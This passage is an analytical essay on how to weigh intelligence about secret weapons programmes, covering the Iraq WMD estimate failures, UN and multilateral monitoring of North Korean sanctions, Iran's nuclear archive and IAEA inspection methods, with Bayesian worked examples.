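In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. A centrifuge needs a strong, light tube as its rotor, and the CIA concluded that these were most likely for enriching uranium. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, strengthened that view by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were probably for an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy.

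The best clue was in the inspectors' old records, which showed that in 1996 Iraq had declared a rocket, the Nasser 81, that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The Army centre's two rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known those dimensions. They had called the precision Iraq demanded excessive for a rocket without knowing what precision the Nasser 81, or the Italian rocket it was copied from, required. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications, but in September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea as unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

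Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which together could have made 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that is about 0.35 SWU per centrifuge, less than a tenth of the figure analysts use for North Korea's centrifuges. The Department of Energy noted that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

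All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. But a purchase supports one explanation over another only if the first makes the purchase more likely. These tubes matched a known rocket exactly and suited a centrifuge badly. Still, the rocket explanation did not fully account for the precision Iraq wanted. Investigators later found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still seeking precise ones abroad, which they attributed largely to inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

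The Department of Energy nevertheless supported the overall judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Its analyst later told the commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before the war. Only the State Department's bureau dissented, so readers who only counted the agencies in favour would have missed how weak the technical case was.

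A simple check also discredited the Niger reports. The American embassy in Rome received the underlying documents in October 2002, but the CIA had not verified that they were authentic when Bush referred to African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

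### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The judgement about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum abroad, and the foreign intelligence service that interviewed him would not let American officers question him. It passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described mobile factories that could make biological agents while evading inspectors, and claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

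The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to establish whether Curveball was truthful. Its officers considered themselves a "conduit" and left the matter to analysts, who found his account detailed, technically plausible and consistent with other information. Such checks are useful, but a trained engineer could invent a workable design, and some of Curveball's information was publicly available. In December 2002 a CIA officer argued that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had visited certain places, not that he knew of weapons work there. An analyst who believed Curveball argued that the officer did not know the source's reporting well enough to judge it, and the analyst's view prevailed.

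Satellite images contradicted one of Curveball's central claims. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall stood across the route he said the mobile units used at one site. American analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When CIA officers questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

The estimate cited several sources for the mobile factories, but the three other than Curveball had each supplied only one report. One withdrew his claim in October 2003. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his original report, so analysts used it again in the October 2002 estimate. PBS (2004) describes the exiles on whom the agencies relied as eager for an American invasion. That was a reason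 for caution, but the commission concluded that the group's sources had little effect on the overall assessments and found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball.

According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be inventing his story. The division chief says he later warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and deputy director, John McLaughlin. Tenet denied this, and McLaughlin did not remember being warned. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile the accounts, but it found no evidence that anyone told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

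After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004 and suggested that he had lied to gain permanent asylum.

### The tanker trucks

In the spring of 2002, satellite images showed trucks moving material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. Some of the trucks were tankers of a distinctive type that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts identified suspicious signs at about 11 sites, including unusual security and freshly graded soil. They concluded that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and then that it must have made many of them within the past year.

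Kerr notes that the trucks could decontaminate an area after a chemical leak but could also be used to fight fires. After the war, American image analysts re-examined Al Musayyib, one of the sites with the strongest apparent signs, using inspections and interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the activity there had been conventional maintenance and supply.

The apparent increase in truck movements could also have resulted from greater satellite coverage. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, with a major expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to see the new activity. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed. Al Musayyib had not been a regular target before then, so they had no record of normal traffic there.

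Suppose a tanker is visible at a depot one day in ten. Twenty images, each taken on a different day, would show it about twice, and 60 would show it about six times, although nothing at the depot had changed. Analysts can avoid mistaking more images for more activity by dividing sightings by the number of usable images and comparing only sites that satellites covered in both periods.

The WMD Commission wrote that the increase "may have been due, at least in part" to extra imaging, and that it could not rule out this effect on the estimate. The change in coverage and the analysts' ignorance of it are well documented, but how much of the increase was real remains unknown.

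Human sources gave the truck theory little support. The agencies rated none of the human-source reports on chemical production highly reliable and only six moderately reliable. One report described a factory that would make castor oil for use in sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, but not sarin. Analysts knew this but did not distrust the report. They took it to mean that the factory could make both poisons.

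### From weak evidence to high confidence

Each stage of the argument about the trucks depended on the one before. Analysts had to be right that the trucks carried chemical weapons, that the number of trips meant the weapons had reached military units, and that this required recent production. If each step had a 70% chance of being right once the previous ones were granted, the chance that the whole chain held would be:

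0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

Even if the chain of inference failed, Iraq could still have been making chemical weapons, but the trucks were not enough to justify high confidence that it was. The 70% figure is invented. Both inquiries described the general mistake as "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward.

In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had a chemical stockpile of between 10 and 100 tonnes, based on discrepancies in its accounts. The 2002 estimate took the top of that range, 100 tonnes, as its lower limit. Its upper limit of 500 tonnes came from considerations such as the size of Iraq's stockpile before 1991 and how much it could deliver. The estimate admitted that the agencies had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but it did not make clear that the baseline consisted largely of accounting gaps.

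Reports about one kind of weapon also affected judgements about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because a state hiding one kind of weapon seemed likely to be hiding the other. His fabricated reports therefore supported two of the estimate's main judgements, on biological and chemical weapons.

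Analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A CIA memorandum on the mobile laboratories stated that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Before the war, several human sources reported that Iraq had no banned weapons, but officers tended to dismiss these reports as disinformation. CIA nuclear analysts later told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. They had no such source, so they were unlikely to receive evidence that would change their minds.

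Repetition made the evidence look broader than it was. Almost 100 reports came from one man, Curveball. The commission found that frequent articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing could make a claim seem confirmed even when they all drew on the same source. For example, if a report of mobile laboratories is three times as likely when the laboratories exist as when they do not, four independent reports would raise an analyst's odds from even to 81 to 1 (3⁴), a probability of about 99%. Four reports from one man repeating himself would raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

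### What an unsuccessful search should change

A search that finds nothing should reduce confidence that weapons exist, provided that it had some chance of finding them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the reduction:

new probability = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here p is the probability that weapons exist before the search, and d is the chance that the search would find them if they did. The formula assumes that searchers never mistake something innocent for a weapon. Two illustrative starting points give these results:

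| Chance that the search would find existing weapons | Starting from 80% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 29% | 66% |

An analyst who starts out 95% sure that Iraq has weapons can reasonably remain suspicious after a fairly good search finds nothing. Bayes' theorem does not determine what the starting figure should be. But a search that finds nothing cannot raise the probability, though the CIA memorandum on UNSCOM's searches seemed to imply that it could.

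The memorandum was mistaken, because a search that finds nothing can make well-hidden weapons more likely while making weapons of any kind less likely. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 40 have badly hidden weapons, 40 have well-hidden weapons and 20 have none. A search that exposes 90% of the badly hidden weapons and 10% of the well-hidden ones would find nothing in 60 countries: 4 with badly hidden weapons, 36 with well-hidden weapons and 20 with none. Among those 60, the share with well-hidden weapons is 60%, up from 40%, so an analyst is right to think that any remaining weapons are probably well hidden. But the share with weapons of either kind is 67%, down from 80%.

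Further unsuccessful searches should reduce confidence again. If three independent searches each had a 50% chance of success and all found nothing, an initial confidence of 80% would fall to 33%. If all three covered the same buildings, the second and third would reduce it much less. UNSCOM's record suggests that the chance of success was well above zero but well below certainty, since its inspectors eventually exposed a large biological programme that Iraq had hidden from them for about four years.

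After inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little chance of detecting a laboratory on a truck, so several more years without evidence should have left their estimate roughly unchanged. The apparent reasons for becoming more confident that Iraq was armed were the tubes, Curveball and the trucks, and each was weaker evidence than the October estimate indicated.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

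The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led body that coordinated the post-war search, reported in September 2004. According to the WMD Commission's summary of the group's findings, Saddam at first planned to hide many of his weapons from the inspectors. Their early visits were more intrusive than he expected, and in the summer of 1991 he ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq did not document the destruction properly, so the gaps in its accounts came largely from weapons that no longer existed.

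Saddam wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still be dangerous. Proving that he had no banned weapons would have revealed his weakness to his neighbours, so Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing incriminating to hide. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew about the decision to stop the weapons programmes. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some continued to believe that he was keeping chemical weapons in reserve.

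The group investigated the 11 sites associated with the trucks and inspected two in depth, finding no chemical munitions at either. It interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, all of whom denied any such work since 1990. Documents and site visits supported their denials, which alone would be weak evidence because the scientists had reason to fear punishment. The group also examined two trailers that American forces had captured in 2003. The CIA had called them probable biological weapons plants, and Curveball had recognised components in photographs. The group judged that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

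Searchers in Iraq found dozens of chemical munitions made before 1991, and questions remained about hundreds more. Iraq's intelligence service had kept small laboratories to research poisons. Saddam hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and he kept some of the necessary staff and equipment. The searchers found no indication that he had restarted nuclear weapons work, and former senior officials said that conditions in 2002 would have made this impossible.

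### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Defenders of the intelligence agencies argue that the agencies could hardly have concluded Iraq was disarmed. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and repeatedly obstructed inspectors, and other major intelligence services believed he had banned weapons. UN inspectors could not account for some of the old weapons. Even a spy close to Saddam might not have settled whether Iraq still had them, because Saddam's own commanders were unsure.

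The WMD Commission accepted much of this, but it criticised the agencies for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption, relying on evidence whose flaws they could have found, and failing to tell policymakers how little they knew. It did not fault them for suspecting that Iraq had kept weapons, or for failing to discover a secret known to a handful of people. The commission found that in 12 years they had not produced a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. Such an analysis might not have changed their conclusion, but their readers would have known that another explanation existed.

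The same agencies did much better on Libya, which announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical programmes. According to Arms Control Today's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, their assessments were largely accurate, although they somewhat overestimated Libya's ability to make nuclear weapons. The agencies had penetrated the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official. This suggests that good access to a supplier can partly make up for poor access to the state.

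Whether political pressure distorted the estimate is harder to settle. The Senate committee and the commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Three Democratic senators disagreed, citing forceful public statements and repeated requests to revise assessments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) describes the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate as suggesting, but not proving, undue influence. Even without instructions, analysts may have adapted to what they thought their superiors wanted. The commission also found that their working environment did not encourage scepticism.

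Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the Senate committee eventually concluded that the intelligence of the time did not support several specific claims by the administration about Iraq's weapons. Errors by the intelligence agencies therefore do not fully explain what the public heard before the war.

### The programme missed before 1991

Analysts feared a hidden Iraqi programme in 2002 partly because they had missed a real one. During the 1980s Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors routinely checked the nuclear material it declared, but they had little means of discovering whether it had left anything out. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying several methods of enriching uranium, and by 1990 it had built four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help.

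Intelligence agencies missed the scale of the programme too. In November 1990 American analysts estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later declared 30,165 litres, as well as 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents.

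In terms of the Bayesian example, analysts in 1990 overestimated their chance of detecting a secret programme, so they were too reassured by not having seen one. Many analysts in 2002 made the opposite mistake, giving almost no weight to searches that found nothing. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, later said that analysts had feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

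That experience was a good reason to collect more information and publish wider ranges, but a weaker reason to raise the estimate itself, because Iraq had changed between 1990, when analysts misjudged it, and 2002. Bombing had destroyed many of its nuclear facilities, inspectors had spent more than seven years dismantling what remained, and sanctions had driven many of its scientists abroad.

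## Reports by UN panels, coalitions and independent analysts

Governments publicised Curveball's claims about Iraq but kept his identity and interviews secret. UN panels, coalitions and independent analysts also report on closed weapons programmes, and some publish enough evidence for readers to check their findings.

| Author | Main sources | Interest in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel | Governments, shipping and company records, visits | Experts' home governments may press them |
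| Coalition of states | Members' intelligence, private firms, public records | Members usually want tighter sanctions |
| Research institute | Commercial images, trade data, state media | Reputation, funding, sometimes a policy position |
| Government briefing the IAEA | Spies, intercepted messages, satellites | Wants the agency to act against a rival |
| Exile group | Contacts inside the country | Wants the government to fall |

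### The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea

The UN Security Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, to monitor how states applied its sanctions and to investigate breaches. The panel, which had eight experts in its later years, never had the access to North Korea that inspectors have. It studied the fuel, machine parts, weapons, workers and money that crossed the country's borders.

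A typical case began with a tip from a member state, such as a photograph of two tankers side by side at sea. The experts compared it with the ships' tracking signals, looked up the owners and insurers, and followed payments through banks. They wrote to the companies and governments concerned and reported any answers or failures to reply. They could ask for documents but not force anyone to hand them over. Such evidence can show that a weapons programme is buying pumps and who paid for them, but not how much uranium the programme enriches.

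The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*, a former member calls the loss of these regular reports, with their photographs and testimony, the most serious result of the panel's closure.

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea included Russian and Chinese nationals, and its members had to agree on a text. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) cites the view that the Russian and Chinese members provided a "challenge function", which was often inconvenient but made the panel's conclusions more powerful. The need for agreement could also keep sound evidence out. In NK News' *UN Panel of Experts*, former members describe dropped evidence, resistance to some investigations and pressure to shorten reports. In 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*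 (2024), another former member describes strong political pressure from states, despite the experts' nominal independence. The panel's published findings therefore deserved extra weight, but a finding may be missing only because somebody blocked it.

In March 2024 the panel reported on arms shipments from North Korea to Russia. Later that month Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The vote was 13 to 1 in favour of renewal, with China abstaining, according to the UN record of the meeting. Russia's representative called the panel a "weapon" of the West and accused it of relying on biased information, newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative replied that Russia wanted to silence investigators who had begun to report on its violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

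The timing supports the American explanation, but Russia also wanted a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime, a proposal other members refused. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remained legally binding.

### Eleven states take over the reporting

In October 2024 eleven countries announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

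| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Individual experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals | Eleven states, without Russia or China |
| Legal standing | Security Council mandate | Agreement among the members |
| Access | Could ask any UN member for information; no inspections in North Korea | Members' intelligence and public sources; no inspections in North Korea |
| Check on findings | Agreement among the experts | Members' own evaluation; in 2026, notice to most countries named |
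| Reports | 20 between 2010 and 2024 | Three between May 2025 and September 2026 |

Aaron Arnold, a former panel member, predicted in RUSI's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* (2024) that many states, including those the team was most likely to expose, would not find it credible without a Council mandate. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a UN body. The forecast suggests the team could admit more members and explain more about how it works.

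The eleven governments appear to regard their team as a stopgap. Alongside the third report, they asked the Council to restore the panel to its old strength (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*). The EU, Australia and the United States imposed sanctions in October 2026 that built on the team's reporting, according to News' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026). All three already supported the sanctions regime, so this does not show that the team can persuade anyone else.

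The team's three reports cover military trade with Russia, cybercrime and overseas labour. The second estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Of that, $1.4 billion came from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Outsiders can check much of such a total because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger. Attributing the thefts to North Korea requires other evidence, since the thief's name is not on the ledger.

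38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) judged the team's second report one of the most detailed accounts of these operations, but found that it listed many laundering methods without showing how they fitted together. In one case, suspected North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables and then struggled to move the money. The reviewer took their clumsiness as a sign that they were not the same people as North Korea's trained hackers, a distinction the team had blurred.

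MSMT gave 35 countries advance notice of its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and included replies that contained substantial new information. This partly replaces the challenges that findings faced within the old panel. A country named in the report can correct an error this way, but it has no vote on the text.

The labour report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives the number as "around 100,000", which is near the top of that range.

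A simple multiplication helps to test the money estimate. The team puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year for each worker:

35,600 workers × $7,500 = $267 million

101,280 workers × $7,500 = $760 million

The team also estimates that monthly wages in Russia may be up to five times those in China, where most of the workers are. The lowest headcount therefore cannot produce even the lowest revenue estimate, $450 million, at ordinary wages. Reaching that figure would require more workers, or some who are much better paid, such as IT workers earning up to $10,000 a month.

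North Korea called the report illegal and defended its labour exchanges as legitimate. It did not deny that the workers were present, which gives some support to the claim that they exist but not to any particular number.

### Independent institutes

Research institutes can publish their images and calculations in full because they have fewer secrets to protect than governments. Their findings can also contradict official records. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024. They estimated that the tankers had taken more than a million barrels, or about 23,000 a visit. UN members had reported supplying North Korea with only about 60% of the 500,000 barrels of refined oil it was permitted for the year. The number of visits is stronger evidence than the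 estimated number of barrels, which depends on how full each tanker was when it left.

Research institutes vary in how independent they are of governments. They rely on companies for images, as Planet's restrictions on pictures of Iran showed, and on donors for money. Some also accept documents from governments. The Institute for Science and International Security published detailed studies of Iranian nuclear papers that Israel had selected and supplied, though the technical analysis was the institute's own.

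Several institutes can also rely on the same source without making this obvious. An annex on North Korea's nuclear work in MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reports that plutonium separation had probably restarted at Yongbyon and cites a statement by IAEA Director General Grossi as corroboration. The annex does not identify the team's own source. If the participating states had learned of the restart from the IAEA, Grossi's statement would not be independent corroboration.

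### The archive Israel took from Tehran

Governments also pass intelligence to the IAEA directly. By November 2011 more than ten states had given the agency information about possible weapons work in Iran. The agency compared this information with its own inspection records and Iran's purchases abroad. Some governments let the IAEA study documents but forbade it to give Iran copies. This protected their sources but made it harder for Iran to rebut any forgery.

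On the night of 31 January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about half a tonne of records. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the theft on 30 April. He described 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs, mostly about a weapons project called Amad. Israel shared material with the IAEA and allied governments and showed selected documents to journalists and researchers, but did not publish the whole collection. Iran called the documents fabrications.

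Netanyahu wanted the United States to leave the 2015 nuclear deal, and President Trump announced the US withdrawal eight days after Netanyahu's announcement. His interest in the outcome was a reason to check the documents rather than ignore them.

The IAEA had already reported the archive's broad story in December 2015, when it concluded that Iran ran a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued afterwards, but found no credible sign of any after 2009. The archive's most useful addition was detail about people, equipment and places. Inspectors could test the papers without trusting Israel by visiting the places and taking samples.

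In September 2019 Netanyahu said that the archive had revealed a site near Abadeh, in south-central Iran. The IAEA, which calls the site Marivan, asked in January 2020 to visit it and another site, Varamin. Iran refused for months, then let inspectors into both in August and September. Swabs from both contained uranium particles produced by human activity. Inspectors had already found such particles at Turquzabad, a warehouse in Tehran that Netanyahu named at the UN in September 2018.

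A laboratory can tell from a particle's composition whether the uranium was processed, and from its isotopes whether it was enriched. The traces also survive attempts to clean a building, because it is very hard to remove every speck of dust. But a few particles do not show how much uranium was present or what it was for, and their age is often hard to establish. Netanyahu claimed that Iran had removed 15 kg of radioactive material from Turquzabad. Samples from the site supported his claim that nuclear material had been there but could not confirm the quantity.

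Iran demolished the buildings at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004, so sampling there could add little. In 2022 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare uranium metal used at the site. Without samples from the original buildings, the agency relied much more on documents and other information than it did for its findings about Varamin and Turquzabad.

In May 2025 the IAEA judged that Varamin, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also judged that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, but it did not know where these had gone. The dispute at the IAEA Board in June 2025 was partly about these undeclared activities.

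Iran still rejects that account. It suggested that sabotage might explain the contamination at Varamin and Turquzabad, and it attributed the particles at Marivan to an old mine where a foreign organisation had worked. The IAEA stopped asking about the Marivan particles in 2023 but maintained its assessment that Iran had prepared explosive tests there. Sampling cannot show why Iran's leaders kept the archive. Netanyahu said they planned to resume weapons work, whereas the IAEA reported in 2025 that it had no credible indication of a continuing structured programme.

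### Weighing a third-party report

The most useful part of any report is the raw evidence it publishes, because readers can use it to look for mistakes that the author missed. They can check a photograph of a missile part and its markings, but not a claim attributed only to "a participating state". Readers also need to trace each claim to its origin, since several reports may come from one source, as they did with the Iraqi defector known as Curveball.

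An author's interest in a conclusion matters because it affects what the author would publish if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a damaging accusation is 50% likely to be true. If a rival government would make the accusation 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the reader's confidence only to 60%. If a more careful author would also publish it 90% of the time when it was true, but only 10% of the time when it was false, the reader's confidence should rise to 90%. A rival's accusation can therefore justify an investigation even if it is weak evidence on its own.

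A source's past accuracy also helps readers judge its new claims, provided they count its errors. An Iranian exile group publicly exposed Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors saw centrifuges there the following February. In 2015 the group said Iran had another secret enrichment plant, in Tehran, and illustrated the claim with a picture of a heavy door that analysts traced to an Iranian safe company's website. The group's accuracy about Natanz was a reason to examine the Tehran claim, but that claim still needed its own evidence.

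The report that North Korean missiles had struck Ukraine passes these tests well. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined wreckage from Kharkiv in January 2024. It published photographs and identified the missile as North Korean from its steering parts, the bolt pattern around the igniter and Korean lettering. Three UN panel experts visited Ukraine in April, shortly before their mandate ended, and reached the same conclusion, according to press accounts cited by MSMT. Both groups depended on access from Ukraine, which gained from the conclusion. But faking the evidence would have required convincing North Korean missile parts, and Conflict Armament Research later documented four more missiles. One had parts marked "113", possibly the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar. The wreckage showed who made the missiles but not how many Russia had received. For that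 number, MSMT relies on one state's figure of at least 100.

It is still unclear how many artillery rounds North Korea has sent to Russia. One participating state estimated that 49 shipments by sea carried up to 9 million rounds in 2024, or up to 750,000 a month. The Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over the 20 months from August 2023 to March 2025, or 210,000 to 290,000 a month. The centre counted only 122 mm and 152 mm munitions, which may explain part of the gap.

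The published images show ships and containers but not what was inside them. The team names four ships that the UN panel had also reported, which strengthens the evidence for the route but not for the quantity. Some of the panel's information may have come from the team's eleven governments. Those governments also gain from a high figure, and two of them, the United States and Britain, made confident public claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

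The same state also reported that North Korea had sent more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment since September 2023. If 20,000 containers had carried all 9 million rounds, each would have held 450. A 152 mm shell weighs about 44 kg without its propellant, so 450 would weigh roughly 20 tonnes, near the practical limit for many standard containers. Smaller rounds would fit more easily, but containers full of other equipment would leave less room for rounds. The 9 million figure is therefore physically possible if the containers were heavily loaded, but outsiders would need packing lists or a count at the Russian depots to confirm it.

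## What inspectors find when they return

Inspectors who return to a closed programme can open containers and enter buildings that outsiders have only photographed. This shows them the state of the programme when they arrive. To learn what happened while they were away, they depend on what the host recorded, kept or failed to clean up.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and to North Korea in 2007. They had faced much the same task in South Africa in 1991 and in North Korea in 1992. Those were first inspections, but both countries had already run their main plants for years without inspectors.

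### How inspectors rebuild a record

The host starts by declaring what it now holds and what it has made, used, moved or destroyed since the last count. Inspectors treat the declaration as claims to test. Even a false declaration can help them, because it commits the state to dates and quantities that evidence can contradict.

Inspectors then check the buildings against the declared designs. In Iraq, UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, was responsible for biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its inspectors identified the function and contents of each building, new or old, at a site, according to *Report by Hans Blix*, a statement by the commission's head. They also checked equipment that their predecessors had tagged, and at some sites they used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried structures.

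Next comes a full count, in which inspectors identify, weigh and measure again every item without an intact seal.

Samples can reveal some of what happened during the absence. Chemists can date plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so whatever americium a sample contains has built up since the last separation:

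americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Residues with those three ratios would point to separations in three different years, although a mixture of old and new plutonium gives a misleading date in between. Similar methods exist for uranium, but its decay products build up so slowly that a tiny particle often contains too few to measure.

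Operating records let inspectors compare a plant's declared output with what it could physically have made. For an enrichment plant, they draw up a balance of U-235. The waste is usually the largest source of error because there is so much of it. Suppose a plant left 300 tonnes of waste uranium containing 0.4% U-235, or 1,200 kg of the isotope. A 2% error in measuring the waste could put the balance off by 24 kg, almost a significant quantity. Better instruments might reduce that error but would not eliminate it.

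Graphite reactors, like North Korea's older one, allow another check. Neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, so inspectors can use samples from the core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime, but not to find out where the plutonium went.

The gaps in the record that inspectors can never fully close usually concern material that the host used up or destroyed without witnesses. In December 1998, Iraq had 228 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive suitable for nuclear weapons and for quarrying, under IAEA seal. It later declared that it had moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian use. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes how inspectors resealed the remaining 196 tonnes, followed the paperwork for the rest and found traces of HMX at the declared sites. They found no sign of any other use, but no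 technical method could determine how much HMX Iraq had actually blown up.

### North Korea, 1992

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Its reactor had been running since 1986. Inspectors visited six times between that May and February 1993, and took swabs and waste samples at the separation laboratory.

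The americium in the samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented. This was strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but it did not show whether the undeclared plutonium was grams or kilograms.

To establish how much plutonium North Korea had already produced, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to examine two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA lost a second chance in 1994, when workers unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without recording each rod's position. Measurements of selected rods could have shown whether they had been in the core since 1986 or had replaced an earlier load. Estimates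 of the early plutonium production therefore still ranged from the declared 90 grams to around 10 kg.

### South Africa, 1991–1993

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and inspectors began checking its declaration that November. Its pilot enrichment plant had made highly enriched uranium from the late 1970s until early 1990. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had used the uranium to build six nuclear bombs and begin a seventh, and had dismantled them all before joining the treaty.

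South Africa's government let inspectors talk to former staff of the weapons programme and visit any place they had reason to see. It had shredded most of the weapon designs, but the enrichment plant's operating logs survived, as did records of the uranium that had gone into the bombs. The IAEA used the logs to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and compared the result with the stock South Africa held. The U-235 figures did not match at first, largely because of uncertainty about the waste, and further work narrowed the difference. Inspectors also watched the government disable two shafts it had drilled for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert.

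In 1993 the IAEA reported no indication that South Africa's declared stock was incomplete. It also cautioned that completeness is inherently difficult to prove in a country with a large, long-running programme. South Africa's cooperation allowed inspectors to test its account in many ways, but the old waste measurements remained inexact.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

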